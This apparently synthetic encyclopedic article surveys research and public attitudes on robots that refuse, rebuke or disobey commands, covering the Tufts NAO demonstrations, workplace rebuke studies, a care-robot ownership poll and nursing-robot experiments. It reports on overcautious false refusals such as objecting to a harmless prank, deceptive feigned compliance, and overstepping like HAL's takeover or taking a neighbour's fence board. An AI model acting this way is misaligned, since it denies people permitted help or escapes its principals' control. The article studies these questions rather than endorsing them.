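# Public concerns about robots that refuse or challenge commands

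## What it means for a robot to refuse a command

Most robots that take spoken orders either carry them out or try and fail. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in human-robot interaction have also built robots that deliberately refuse some orders. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described an early example, a small robot at Tufts University with a program that decided whether to accept an order and gave a reason if it did not. Other robots also rebuke the person who gave the order. Some people who see these robots doubt that the machines understand what is going on. Others ask what the robots record, who chose their standards, and whether they shift authority from the person giving the command (the user) to the employer that put the robot to work (the deployer) or the company that built it (the manufacturer).

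Refusal here means a robot's decision not to carry out a command that it has understood. An objection is a protest, question or rebuke that the robot addresses to the user. The two often occur together, but a robot can protest and then comply, or decline with a bare "no". It could also say "okay" and then never do the job, which would be a refusal without an objection. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) advises caution about this last tactic because it may deceive users and give them a false idea of how the robot works.

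A robot that malfunctions also fails to carry out the command, but it hasn't decided not to. A motor may stick, or the speech software may get a word wrong. From across the room, a broken robot and a refusing one can look the same because both may just stand there. Briggs and colleagues retell a borderline case from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium. The deposit lies among caustic vapours, so the robot's rule to obey conflicts with its rule to protect itself, and it ends up circling the spot and answering questions with Gilbert and Sullivan lyrics. Speedy has not refused, because it never reaches a decision. Briggs and colleagues then rewrite the scene with a robot that can refuse, which reports over the radio that the vapours may damage it. Giving a reason lets the user respond to the refusal, and here the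 engineers answer that they may die without the selenium, so the robot goes.

Refusal also differs from acting outside instructions. A robot that refuses does not do what a person ordered, while a system acting outside its instructions does something nobody ordered or uses means nobody allowed. Popular fiction tends to mix the two. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, which Briggs and Scheutz wrote for general readers, opens with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to open the pod bay door. By then HAL has also seized the spacecraft and killed most of the crew, and those acts were not refusals.

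Sometimes a robot oversteps because it does not question a command. In one example from Briggs and colleagues, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot walks out and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. It takes the board without stopping to ask whether the order covers it.

### The five checks

Briggs and Scheutz borrowed their scheme from linguistics, where "felicity conditions" are the circumstances that must hold before a request can succeed as a request. They also drew on a distinction between grasping what a speaker wants and agreeing to it. A listener may understand "Could you deliver the package?" perfectly well and still decline. Faced with an order to do X, the robot should ask itself:

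1. Knowledge: have I learned how X is done?
2. Capacity: is my body capable of X, at present and in general?
3. Goal priority and timing: can I do X at this moment, or does something else come first?
4. Social role and obligation: does my role oblige me to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would X violate a norm, that is, a shared rule about what people or robots should do here?

The first three checks concern ability. A robot that has never learned to fold laundry fails the first, a robot with a broken arm fails the second, and a robot in the middle of another job may fail the third. A robot that does not know how to do a task might be able to learn, in which case it should work out who could teach it and how long that would take. Briggs and colleagues call refusals based on inability uncontroversial and attribute the unease to the other two checks, where the robot could do as the user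 says but does not.

The fourth check concerns who is speaking and what the robot's job is. The 2015 program recognised two ranks. A supervisor could oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, and an administrator could also oblige it to pursue certain reserved ones. A passer-by with neither rank could not oblige it to do anything. An example in Scientific American shows why this check is needed. A care robot is sitting with an elderly woman who has dozed off on a park bench, and it leaves when a prankster orders it to buy him a pizza. The speaker's standing alone does not determine whether the robot should obey. In another example from Briggs and colleagues, a care home resident asks the robot to come to her room, and it follows her although its current duty is to stay in the common area.

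For the fifth check the program had a single principle. An act counts as unsafe if it might harm any agent, the robot included, and a robot may leave an unsafe act undone. One rule joins the last two checks, where α is the robot and φ is the goal:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot takes on a goal if it is obligated to achieve it and has no permission not to. Danger gives the robot a permission that overrides the obligation in that instance, but the user keeps their authority over the robot. As Ackerman noted at the time in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, the robot also treats an act as acceptable by default unless it knows the act to be dangerous, which includes cases where its sensors have detected nothing.

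### Oil and a hot stove

That default matters in the best-known example from Scientific American. An owner who wants to dress a salad tells a household robot to get the olive oil from the kitchen and bring it to the dining table. The owner, busy with something else, then tells the robot to pour, not realising that it is still in the kitchen. The robot pours the oil onto a hot stovetop and starts a fire.

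Taken literally, the order passes every check but the fifth. The robot knows how to pour, it has a working arm and a bottle in its grip, and nothing stops it from tipping the bottle at this moment. The owner plainly has the authority to give the order. The order fails the fifth check because burning oil could harm the people in the house.

Arguably, the order should fail earlier, at the third check. The owner wants oil on the salad, and the salad is in the next room. A robot that connected the second order with the first would conclude that it cannot yet do what the owner means, and would say that it has not reached the table. It would not need to judge whether the order was dangerous. In *Getting Robots to Say No* (Mirsky, 2016), Briggs similarly says that a machine must weigh a person's literal command against the intention behind it. His example is a driver who is running late and demands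 more speed, but clearly does not intend to crash.

The robot needs a lot of information to reject the order by either route. To reject it on timing, the robot must know which room it is in and remember what the oil is for. To reject it on safety, the robot must recognise that the surface under the spout is a stovetop and detect that it is hot, which a camera may not show. It must also know that the bottle holds oil and that oil on a hot surface can catch fire. If any of this safety information is missing, the robot cannot prove the act unsafe, so by default it carries out a command it should have refused, an error called a missed refusal.

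A blunter rule, such as "never pour oil near a hot stove", would cause the opposite problem. If the same owner wanted oil in a frying pan the next evening, the robot would commit a false refusal, turning down a command it should have carried out. To tell the two situations apart, the robot has to detect both the pan and the owner's purpose.

### The 2015 demonstrations

The robot in the Tufts demonstrations was a NAO, a humanoid 23 inches tall with cameras and sonar, and it stood on a table. It sat down and stood up on request. When a person told it to walk forward, towards the table's edge, it answered that it could not because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promised to catch it. The robot said okay, and at the next order it walked off the edge into the person's hands.

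The two refusals arose at different stages of the program, which does not run the checks in the order listed. It first checks whether the robot knows how to perform the action, then whether role and permissibility support it. Physical obstacles are detected last, when the robot tries to act. Briggs and Scheutz explain that when the robot was first ordered to walk, it had no belief about any danger, so it accepted the goal. Its walking routine then switched on the sonar, found no surface ahead and reported failure. The robot stored that finding as a belief. When the order was repeated, a rule linking "no support ahead" with possible harm made the action unsafe, and the robot refused before trying. The promise to catch it met an exception to the rule, so the robot no longer objected.

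The robot complied because the person gave it a new fact, not because the person overrode its refusal. It had no way to check that fact. Scientific American calls the robot "credulous" and notes that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The robot could sense only hazards ahead of it, so it would have poured the olive oil if told to.

Two further videos showed the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from someone who lacked the right relationship to it. Briggs and Scheutz presented all of this as proof of concept, called for more systematic tests, and mentioned that they had hand-coded the selection of explanations. The videos show that a program can refuse a command and give a relevant reason, but not how often it would refuse correctly in an ordinary house.

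Reporters treated the research playfully. Ackerman, the robotics editor of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, began with Asimov's laws, captioned a picture of the robot "Never trust a human!" and asked whether the work set a precedent that could doom humanity. He answered, "Sure, maybe," but sided with the researchers, arguing that software that obeyed everyone it met would make a destructive mess. The news agency UPI's story, *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’*, called saying no to humans a "previously unheard-of task" for robots. That was an overstatement, because engineers had already built systems that reported an impossible order and explained the reason, and Briggs and Scheutz cite such work. Their own step was to combine checks of ability, rank and permissibility in one mechanism. The coverage said little about who assigns the ranks or writes the safety rules. The article in *Scientific American*,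 which treats devious or careless human masters as the greater danger, mostly doesn't address that question either.

### Three families of concern

In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed members of the public short videos in which a worker makes an improper request to a robot teammate and the robot responds with some form of rebuke. They then asked what else the viewers would want to know before judging such a robot in a real workplace, and sorted the answers into three groups.

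Technical concerns are doubts about whether the robot can perceive, understand and decide correctly. One viewer asked which keywords the robot uses to recognize what a person is asking. Sociotechnical concerns are doubts about how the robot fits its setting, including the history between the people present, their privacy and whether it reports what they say. A viewer asked whether the robot would tell the absent colleague about the request when he came back. Power-laden concerns are doubts about who gains authority over whom through the robot. A viewer asked whether it had any authority over the two workers, as a manager would.

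These concerns overlap. A robot that reports bad behaviour to a supervisor, for example, raises concerns about both privacy and power. Better engineering would not resolve all of these concerns. Better sensors would help the robot notice a hazard such as a stove, but people would still have to decide whom it should treat as a supervisor and what it should treat as a violation. Briggs and colleagues say that checking whether a command is permissible puts the standards of an organisation, or of society at large, above the intentions of the individual user. They see this as a reason to include the check, but a worker who distrusts the organisation may object to the check for the same reason.

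### Two accounts of power

Mott and colleagues use two existing accounts of power to describe the power-laden concerns. One comes from social psychology, where John French and Bertram Raven identified five "bases of social power" in 1959. These are the sources of one party's ability to influence another, and Raven later added a sixth.

- Reward power rests on the ability to give people something they want. The robot in the videos hands out the codes with which the two workers collect their pay.
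- Coercive power rests on the ability to punish. Several viewers wanted to know whether the robot could do more to a worker than scold.
- Legitimate power rests on a position whose right to give orders other people accept, such as a supervisor's.
- Referent power rests on liking or identification. A company that used an owner's affection for a robot to sell products, a risk that Scientific American raises, would be trading on it.
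- Expert power rests on the belief that the other party knows better, as when an owner defers to the robot because of its sensors.
- Informational power rests on the content of what the other party says. If the robot mentions the table's edge and the user looks and sees it, the fact does the persuading and the robot's standing hardly matters.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins developed the other account, the "matrix of domination", in *Black Feminist Thought* to explain how race, class and gender interlock in the lives of Black women in the United States. She distinguishes four domains of power. In the structural domain, large institutions such as the law and the labour market determine people's relative status, as when a firm ranks a robot above its warehouse staff. The disciplinary domain covers the rules, routines and surveillance that organisations use to control people, including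 a robot's enforcement of its designers' norms on workers. The cultural domain, which Collins calls hegemonic, consists of the ideas that make an arrangement seem natural or right, including any values and biases that creators build into a robot. The interpersonal domain covers how people treat one another day to day, including how a robot affects the behaviour of those around it. Williams (2024) has built a method on Collins's matrix for examining the power that roboticists hold through their design choices.

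The two accounts of power overlap. Mott and colleagues class the robot's ability to enforce its designers' norms as disciplinary power in Collins's account and coercive power in French and Raven's. They class an employer's decision to set the robot over its workers as structural power in Collins's account and legitimate power in French and Raven's. But for the values of the robot's creators, they give only Collins's term, cultural power. French and Raven's bases of power describe a relation between two parties. They work well for a robot and the user in front of it, but are harder to apply to a designer who wrote the rule years earlier and will never meet the user.

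## What people said when asked openly about a robot that rebukes its user

The three families of concern come from a study by Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) at the Colorado School of Mines, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person watched four vignettes (short stories for study participants to judge), each a video about ten seconds long. They rated the robot's replies and answered an open question in their own words.

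In the story, Sam and Riley are building an electronic circuit with a "Team Robot". The robot explains each step, answers questions and keeps track of their time and accuracy. At the end it can open a database and give each of them the code they need to collect their pay. After the fourth step they pause the clock and Sam goes to the restroom. Riley, alone with the robot, then makes one of four improper requests:

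- Paycode: Riley asks for Sam's paycode "while he's gone".
- Cheating: Riley asks the robot to "shave five minutes off our time".
- Insult: Riley tells the robot to agree that Sam is unqualified for the work.
- Prank: Riley wants the robot to pretend not to recognise Sam when he comes back.

On a scale of wrongness from 1 to 7, the viewers rated the paycode request 6.52 on average, cheating 5.18, the insult 5.16 and the prank 3.57. The robot objected to the prank as it did to the rest, even though the prank's rating was below the midpoint of the scale. A viewer who saw no harm in the prank would see the robot's objection as a false refusal. Mott's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, quotes one such viewer, who wrote, "I would be looking for another job," and complained that the robot could not tell situations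 apart even when it heard the word "prank".

The group had almost as many women as men and an average age of 39. Of the 200, 188 were North American, and 148 of the 197 who stated their race described themselves as white. Mott and colleagues accept that their advice on wording may not apply outside this cultural setting.

### Face threat and the four replies

The robot's replies are based on the theory of "face", which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in the 1980s. Face is the good image that people try to keep up for themselves and for one another. Positive face is the wish to be liked and respected, and negative face is the wish to be free to act without interference. A remark that goes against either wish is a face threat. A refusal threatens the user's negative face because the user does not get what they asked for. A rebuke threatens positive face as well because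 the robot is telling the user they did something wrong.

People adjust the strength of a face threat through their choice of words. Linguists distinguish four broad strategies, and the researchers wrote one reply for each:

- Bald on record (the blunt reply) makes the point without softening it: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- Positive politeness (the chummy reply) appeals to the wish to be liked, using familiar language. The robot calls Riley "friend", guesses that Riley is impatient for Sam to return, and asks, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
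- Negative politeness (the formal reply) apologises and refers to a rule. The robot says that it is sorry and that it has a duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things".
- Off record (the evasive reply) hints at disapproval without stating it: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

The researchers call the blunt and formal replies direct, and the chummy and evasive replies indirect. According to the theory, the blunt reply is the harshest of the four and the evasive reply is the mildest. A person who matched the rebuke to the seriousness of the request would save the blunt reply for something like the paycode request and use a much milder one for the prank. The researchers wanted to know whether people expect the same from a robot.

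The replies differ in how clearly they refuse as well as in politeness. The blunt one contains a "no", and the formal one cites a rule against asking. The chummy and evasive replies object without making clear whether the robot will do what Riley wants. One viewer complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". Viewers who rated the indirect replies lower may have disliked the missing answer more than the tone. Each style also had only one sentence, while each request had four wordings, so a chummy reply without the sarcastic line about getting written up might have done better.

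### Ratings online and in the laboratory

*What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) had already used the same story, requests and replies in a laboratory. Its 31 participants came from the university community and were about 24 years old on average. Each sat at a table with a half-built circuit, played Riley and made the requests in person to a Furhat, a talking robot head. They went through all 16 combinations of request and reply. The online viewers watched someone else make the requests and each saw four combinations, with each request and each reply appearing once.

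The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7. For harshness, 1 means extremely polite and 7 extremely harsh.

| Reply | Effective: online | Effective: laboratory | Appropriate: online | Appropriate: laboratory | Harsh: online | Harsh: laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.32 | 5.76 | 5.11 | 3.83 | 4.95 |
| Formal | 5.13 | 5.00 | 6.14 | 5.85 | 2.25 | 2.19 |
| Chummy | 4.63 | 4.12 | 5.24 | 4.62 | 3.18 | 3.27 |
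| Evasive | 4.05 | 3.65 | 5.14 | 4.62 | 3.13 | 2.93 |

Both groups rated the direct replies higher for effectiveness and appropriateness, and rated the formal reply the most appropriate. The evasive reply seemed harsher than the theory predicts. The researchers suspect that a robot head cannot convey a light, nonchalant tone, so the line came across as passive-aggressive.

"Effective" here means that participants thought the reply was likely to deal with the impropriety of the request. Nobody measured whether a real Riley would stop asking. All four replies scored above the midpoint for appropriateness, both online and in the laboratory, so the free-text answers come from a group that, on average, found the robot's behaviour acceptable.

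Mott and colleagues use Bayes factors to judge whether such differences are real. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. They count values above 3 as evidence for an effect and values below one third as evidence against it. Online, the factor for an effect of the reply's style on appropriateness was about 80 trillion, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. The difference was modest, however, at one point on a seven-point scale between the best reply and the worst.

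The ratings do not support the idea that people find indirect replies less natural. In the online study, average naturalness ratings for the four replies ranged from 4.58 to 4.91, with a Bayes factor of 0.24, which counts as evidence against any difference. The study's abstract nevertheless describes indirect language as "uncanny, irritating, or conflicting with other norms of collaboration". That description is based on the free-text answers, in which only five people wrote about the robot's choice of language.

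Laboratory participants rated the blunt reply as much harsher (4.95) than online viewers did (3.83), but the two groups rated the other three replies about the same. This may be because the laboratory participants played the person being rebuked, while the online viewers only watched. If so, the online ratings understate how harsh a blunt rebuke feels to the person who receives it. The groups also differed in age and in how many replies they heard, so the cause is uncertain.

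### Bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues used the laboratory results to derive a rule they call "bounded proportionality". Under this rule, a robot should still match the harshness of its reply to the seriousness of the request, but choose only among direct replies. It would give the blunt reply to requests with material consequences, such as the paycode request and cheating, and the formal reply to social offences, such as the insult and the prank.

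The laboratory ratings fit this rule for switching between replies fairly well, because the best reply depended on the request. For the paycode request, participants found the blunt and formal replies about equally appropriate (5.77 and 5.87), but for the insult they clearly preferred the formal reply (5.68 versus 4.45).

That dependence mostly disappeared online. The Bayes factor for it was 0.12 for effectiveness, which is evidence against it, and 1.28 for appropriateness, which is inconclusive. In their paper on the online study, Mott and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer bounded proportionality whatever the request. A simpler reading is that the online ratings gave a robot little reason to switch between replies, since always using the formal reply would have matched the blunt one on effectiveness and beaten it on appropriateness.

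On one other rating, viewers did apparently want harsher replies to the paycode request, the worse offence. They judged whether each reply was too polite or too harsh for the request, with 4 meaning a good match. Replies to the paycode request averaged 2.83, on the too-polite side, while replies to the prank averaged 3.88. The blunt reply came closest to a match overall. Both studies therefore support avoiding indirect replies, but the evidence for switching between the two direct ones comes mainly from 31 people at one engineering school.

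### What the open question asked

After reading that real-world situations are complicated, all 200 viewers answered an open question about what "additional context" they would "wish to know" if they were evaluating the robot in a real collaborative environment. Their answers ranged from 20 to 99 words.

This question was about missing information, so even a viewer who fully approved of the robot had to come up with something. An answer such as "I would want to know who sees the data" could express worry or simple thoroughness. The researchers, not the viewers, called these answers concerns. But the question did not mention privacy, bias or power, so people who raised these subjects did so unprompted. More people might have agreed that they mattered if asked directly.

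One researcher went through the answers line by line and wrote 194 short labels, or codes, then grouped them into 13 categories and later eight. A second researcher and the senior author revised the coding and settled on three themes with eight subthemes. The team made its coding public, but the paper doesn't report an agreement statistic, which measures how often two people working separately give an answer the same label. Researchers who do this kind of interpretive analysis often leave it out, but without it readers can't tell how much the counts depend on who did the coding.

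In the dissertation, Mott sorted the same answers, along with those of the laboratory participants, under eight headings, one of which was power dynamics. In the journal paper, four of the eight subthemes concern power, one for each domain in Patricia Hill Collins's account. This difference suggests that much of the prominence of power in the later paper comes from the framework the researchers applied.

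These are the counts in the journal paper:

| Family | Subject of the answer | Viewers, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The robot's choice of language | 5 |
| Technical | How the robot works and what it can do | about 75 |
| Sociotechnical | How it weighs severity and context, and the history between the people | about 65 |
| Sociotechnical | What data it collects and whom it tells | about 20 |
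| Power-laden | Its ability to enforce its designers' norms | 17 |
| Power-laden | Its authority in the workplace | 16 |
| Power-laden | Its creators' values and biases | about 15 |
| Power-laden | Its influence over people's behaviour | about 6 |

One answer could receive several codes, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The paper does not report how many viewers raised at least one question about power. The number could be as low as 17, if the same people account for all four rows, and cannot be much above 54, about a quarter of the group.

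### How the robot works

Many of the roughly 75 viewers in the largest group already had an idea of how the robot chose what to say. Some assumed that it picks its answers from a database. Others imagined a flowchart of fixed rules, or a system that learns from training data or from the people who talk to it. Mott and colleagues describe these assumptions as often inaccurate. The database guess was reasonable, however, since the robot in the videos spoke one of four sentences that the researchers had written.

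A few viewers realised that very different programs could produce the same speech, and they wanted to know whether this robot followed fixed rules or had learned from data. The difference would matter to a worker, because a robot with fixed rules should respond to the same request the same way each time, while one that was "learning from the prompts", as one viewer put it, might start accepting requests it used to refuse.

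Several people described tests they would run before trusting the robot. They would have two people swap places, give it moral dilemmas, or see whether it reacts to harassment unrelated to the task. Swapping places is a sensible test because the robot must be able to tell Sam from Riley to judge whose paycode it may hand over.

Most of these answers are requests for an explanation, but some are outright objections. One viewer granted that the robot seemed to know the morally correct responses, then added, "I would not want to collaborate with the robot in a work environment." The viewer complained that the robot's emotional tone was wrong. Based on these answers, the researchers recommend better transparency. That would help the people who asked how the robot works, but it would do little for this viewer, who had already decided against working with it.

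The technical and sociotechnical families are also hard to separate in places. The researchers illustrate their "context" subtheme with a viewer who asked whether the robot uses "some sort of algorithm or scale" to judge how inappropriate a request is. That question is at least as much about the program as about context, so another coder could easily have put it, and others like it, in the technical family.

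### The setting, and what the robot reports

Some of the roughly 65 answers on context concerned Riley's past. One viewer thought the robot would have good reason to answer more harshly if Riley had a history of such requests, and that a politer reply made sense for a first offence. This viewer accepted that the robot should rebuke people but wanted it to do so more fairly.

Other viewers asked about the tone of the team. Mott quotes one who asked whether the workplace welcomed humour from a robot, and another who thought Riley seemed "a bit of a jokester" and that the robot had missed it. A third asked whether the robot was always polite, including when nobody had asked it for anything unethical. The journal paper also quotes a viewer who asked, "is the robot a man or a woman?", but wasn't sure it mattered.

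To take Riley's history into account, the robot would have to remember Riley's earlier requests. Some of the roughly 20 viewers in the data group were asking about this kind of memory. One of them thought that the robot should give employees "ample warning about who is monitoring its data", instead of "cold responses to each request". A robot that forgets everything protects Riley's privacy, but it responds to a tenth offence as if it were the first. Mott and colleagues note that the perception and memory a robot needs to respond to bad behaviour may themselves do harm.

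The paper's claim that the answers underscore the "ubiquity" of concerns about privacy and surveillance goes further than its counts allow. Only about 20 of 200 people, or one in ten, were counted as raising these concerns, and some of them may not have been worried about surveillance at all. The viewer who asked whether the robot would tell Sam, the absent teammate, about the request might have thought Sam would want to know that someone had tried to get his paycode.

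Still, designers would have reason to take privacy risks seriously even if none of the 200 respondents had thought of them. The researchers give the example of a companion robot for teenagers, who might talk to it about sex or their mental health without realising that adults could see the record.

### Authority, enforcement and the designers' values

The power-laden answers are the most relevant to the shift of authority from users to employers and manufacturers, so it matters whether the published examples fit their labels.

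Two viewers asked questions that were clearly about rank at work and about the robot's designers. The first asked whether the robot's authority over Sam and Riley was "like a manager or supervisor, other than paying them out and keeping score". The second wanted to know more about "the creators of the code" to check for "unconscious or conscious biases" in the robot's responses.

The example for enforcing the designers' norms is less clear. The viewer asked what accountability the robot has, and "what kind of accountability can be enforced on the people" who work with it. The viewer asked about enforcement but did not mention designers or their norms, and half of the question is about holding the robot to account, which would limit its power.

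The example of concern about influence over behaviour looks more like approval. The viewer wrote that if the robot records what people ask of it, "it would deter having people say the wrong things". The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that viewers saw the robot's power as useful where it could improve someone's conduct. But that makes "concern" the wrong word for this answer, which could also have gone under data and recording. The researchers chose these quotations to illustrate their categories, so the answers they left out are unlikely to be much clearer.

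Another answer concerns override, which means making the robot comply after it has refused. The viewer wondered whether the robot would keep to its position when people pushed, or whether it would "switch or submit". Mott and colleagues read this as viewers wondering about their own power to change the norms that the robot enforces. The question could just as well come from someone who hoped the robot would stand firm, as Sam would if someone asked it for his paycode a second time.

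The story also gave viewers reasons to think about power. The robot kept score and handed out the paycodes, and the viewer who compared it to a manager mentioned both duties. One of the four requests was an attempt to get at a colleague's pay. A robot that fetched parts and had no access to anyone's wages might have prompted fewer questions about rank and punishment. The viewers were also doing a small paid job for strangers on the internet, so a threat to somebody's paycode may have reminded them of their own situation.

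The study also had no comparison group that watched a robot do what Riley asked, or a human colleague give the same rebuke. An obedient robot with a microphone and a pay database would raise many of the same questions about data and authority, and arguably more urgent ones, since it would have handed over the paycode. The study therefore cannot separate worries about robots that refuse from worries about any robot that listens to people at work and controls their pay.

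### The 2023 survey about sexist remarks

Neither study of Sam and Riley included a direct question about whether a robot should rebuke people at all. An earlier survey by Mott and Williams (2023) came closer. It had 40 participants from Prolific (20 men, 17 women and three non-binary people), aged 19 to 64. Mott gives the full account in her dissertation.

Participants imagined their first day as the "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team with two human colleagues, Alice and Lucas, and three robots. They first described how they handle criticism at work. Next, they watched a video in which a robot named Pepper asks a question about a project and Lucas answers with a sexist comment. They chose the best and worst of several possible responses, which included an apology, a counter-argument and a personal attack, and explained their choices. They then saw storyboards in which robots respond too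 harshly or too meekly to sexist statements, and suggested improvements.

Lucas makes a remark, not an order, so the robot has nothing to refuse. The survey is evidence about whether people want a robot to speak up about bad behaviour, but only indirect evidence about whether it should disobey. The test was also mild, because the researchers, after consulting their ethics board, used a version without slurs, threats or references to violence.

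Participants largely agreed that a rebuke should teach the offender something. One man wrote that overly harsh criticism "is just going to end the conversation instead of getting at ...". In their explanations, participants disliked the apology even more consistently, because it moved the blame from Lucas to the robot. Several considered the effect on bystanders. One man explained that if Pepper apologises, the women on the team learn that the comment was acceptable and that they too should apologise for being insulted.

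A few participants accepted a harsh response from the robot when the offender was not going to learn anyway or when somebody's dignity needed defending. One woman favoured the personal attack because it "will put him in his place" and let the team get on with the project.

Participants disagreed about who should respond to bad behaviour. Some thought everyone on a team shares the duty to point it out, while others left it to managers and people in similar positions. Their view of robots affected whether they applied the same standard to Pepper. One woman who believed in shared responsibility counted the robots as team members, so "they need to correct their team members". A 28-year-old man believed just as firmly that people share this responsibility, but he saw robots as products. If you had paid for one, he wrote, "you wouldn't want that robot to challenge your thoughts and beliefs".

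Others preferred the robot to stay out for reasons mostly unrelated to ownership. A 44-year-old woman thought teams suffer when everyone feels free to criticise, and wanted the robots to "keep everything related to the team task at hand". A 61-year-old woman, who saw guiding her staff as part of her own job, thought a robot might calm a situation but must also "remind people it is not human".

The man who spoke of paying for a robot was defending the buyer's authority. The buyer of a home robot is usually also its user, but in a workplace the employer buys the robot and the worker gives it orders, so the same principle would favour the employer. Some of the later viewers asked who sets the robots' standards. None of the themes from the 2023 survey concerns that question, perhaps because the survey had asked participants to set the standards themselves.

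The dissertation does not report how many of the 40 participants held each view, and a group this small could not show how common the views are anyway. Mott gives different ages in different places for two of the quoted participants, including the woman who wanted robots to correct their team members, so some quotations may belong to other people. That would matter because the link between a person's view of teams and their view of robots depends on matching several answers to the same person.

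Mott and Williams conclude that designers should find out who normally rebukes people in the place where a robot will work. They suggest that in a classroom it may be best to leave rebukes to teachers and other adults, who can respond with more nuance and empathy. In an airport, where strangers meet and few people have a set role towards one another, they think it may be critical for the robot to respond.

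## Polls and judgement studies on whose orders a robot should follow

One man in the 2023 survey said that people who pay for a robot would not want it to challenge their beliefs. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on the design and regulation of robots, had polled its readers on a similar idea in February 2015. The initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* traces the question to one of its earlier polls, on whether a self-driving car should kill a child on the road or sacrifice its passenger. Some readers who sided with the passenger argued, "I bought the car. It should protect me." A care robot complicates that argument because the patient may not own it. A hospital might send it home with the patient, or a relative might buy it to monitor the patient.

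### Ownership and the care robot

The poll described two patients. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic whose doctor has advised her to quit. She orders the robot to fetch her a drink. Jack, 42, is severely obese and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. He orders the robot to fetch him junk food, although his doctor has told him to eat healthily. Readers said how often the robot should obey if the patient owned it and if someone else did.

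Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports on 325 responses. More than three quarters said a robot owned by the patient should obey at least some of the time. Fewer than half said so when someone else owned the robot. The numbers answering "sometimes" and "often" hardly changed, so most of the change was between "always" and "never". Almost half of those who said the patient's own robot should always obey said one owned by someone else never should.

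When the initiative asked directly whether ownership should matter, readers split evenly. This is compatible with the earlier answers, although Robohub presents it as a contrast. If half the readers thought ownership mattered and answered accordingly, they could account for the whole shift. The published results don't show whether the readers who said ownership should matter were the ones whose answers shifted. Readers may also have been thinking about the robot's job. A robot that a hospital sends home has a medical purpose, and a reader could give weight to that purpose without caring who owns the robot.

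The initiative sorted the comments into three attitudes. Readers in the first group prioritised personal autonomy. One wrote, "People should be able to do whatever they want with their property," and another, "The patient's command rules". These two comments agree only if the patient, Emma, owns the robot. If the hospital owns it, the first comment implies that the robot should obey the hospital, while the second still implies that it should obey Emma.

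A second group put health and welfare first and wanted the robot to do "what's best for the patient". A third looked for a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and doctor program together. One reader in this group hoped that robots would "be wrong once in a while", as human nurses are.

Emma's physical condition prevents her from fetching objects herself, so unless somebody else visits, a robot that refuses to bring the drink has decided that she will not have one. The same refusal would only inconvenience an owner who could walk to the kitchen.

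The 325 responses came from people who found the poll and chose to answer it, so the percentages don't show what the public thinks. The shift in answers between the two kinds of owner is more informative because the same readers answered for both. It shows that ownership changes some people's answers, though a different group might have shifted more or less. Readers were also asked about both owners side by side, which made it clear that the poll was about ownership and may have enlarged the shift.

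### A nurse ordered to use force

In experiments from Finland reported in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) told participants a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses to take medicine. The supervising doctor has ordered a nurse, who is either a human or an advanced robot, to make sure the patient takes it, since the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. In some versions the nurse gives the medicine by force, and in others the nurse disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

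Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's decision on ten statements, such as that it was "morally right" or "inhumane". The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval. They ran the basic experiment first, then three more that each added a different complication.

| What varied besides the nurse and the decision | Participants analysed | Variation linked to obeying or disobeying | How much lower the robot scored than the human when it used force |
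|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | 7% | 0.97 |
| The nurse is competent or makes constant mistakes | 981 people online | 3% | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| The patient is alive or dead the next day | 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | 10% | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| The doctor is a human or an AI | 500 people online | 17% | 1.44 |

The third column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with one factor after setting the others aside. The 1.44 in the last row is probably the sum of two gaps, one for the human doctor and one for the AI doctor. The test statistic reported with it fits a gap of about 0.7 points for each doctor, which is in line with the other experiments.

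Overall, participants approved more of nurses who disobeyed the doctor than of nurses who obeyed and used force. They rated the robot nurse lower than the human nurse for using force, but generally rated the two about equally for disobeying.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders in favour of principles such as personal autonomy. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people prefer humane treatment. The experiments can't separate the two because every nurse who disobeys the doctor is also doing what the patient wants. Testing between them would require a version in which the patient asks for the medicine, the doctor orders it, and the robot withholds it.

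Participants also learn from the story that the patient could manage without the medicine. They therefore gave their approval with little reason to suspect that the robot had misread the chart.

The experiment on competence partly addresses this doubt. Participants rated competent nurses higher than error-prone ones, especially for disobeying. They preferred an error-prone human nurse to follow the doctor's order, by 0.35 points, but did not make the same exception for an error-prone robot. They were also more lenient towards an error-prone robot that disobeyed than towards an error-prone human who did. However, the experiment found no reliable difference in how much competence mattered overall for the two kinds of nurse (p = 0.24), so the researchers go too far when they say at one point that competence matters for judgements of humans but not of robots.

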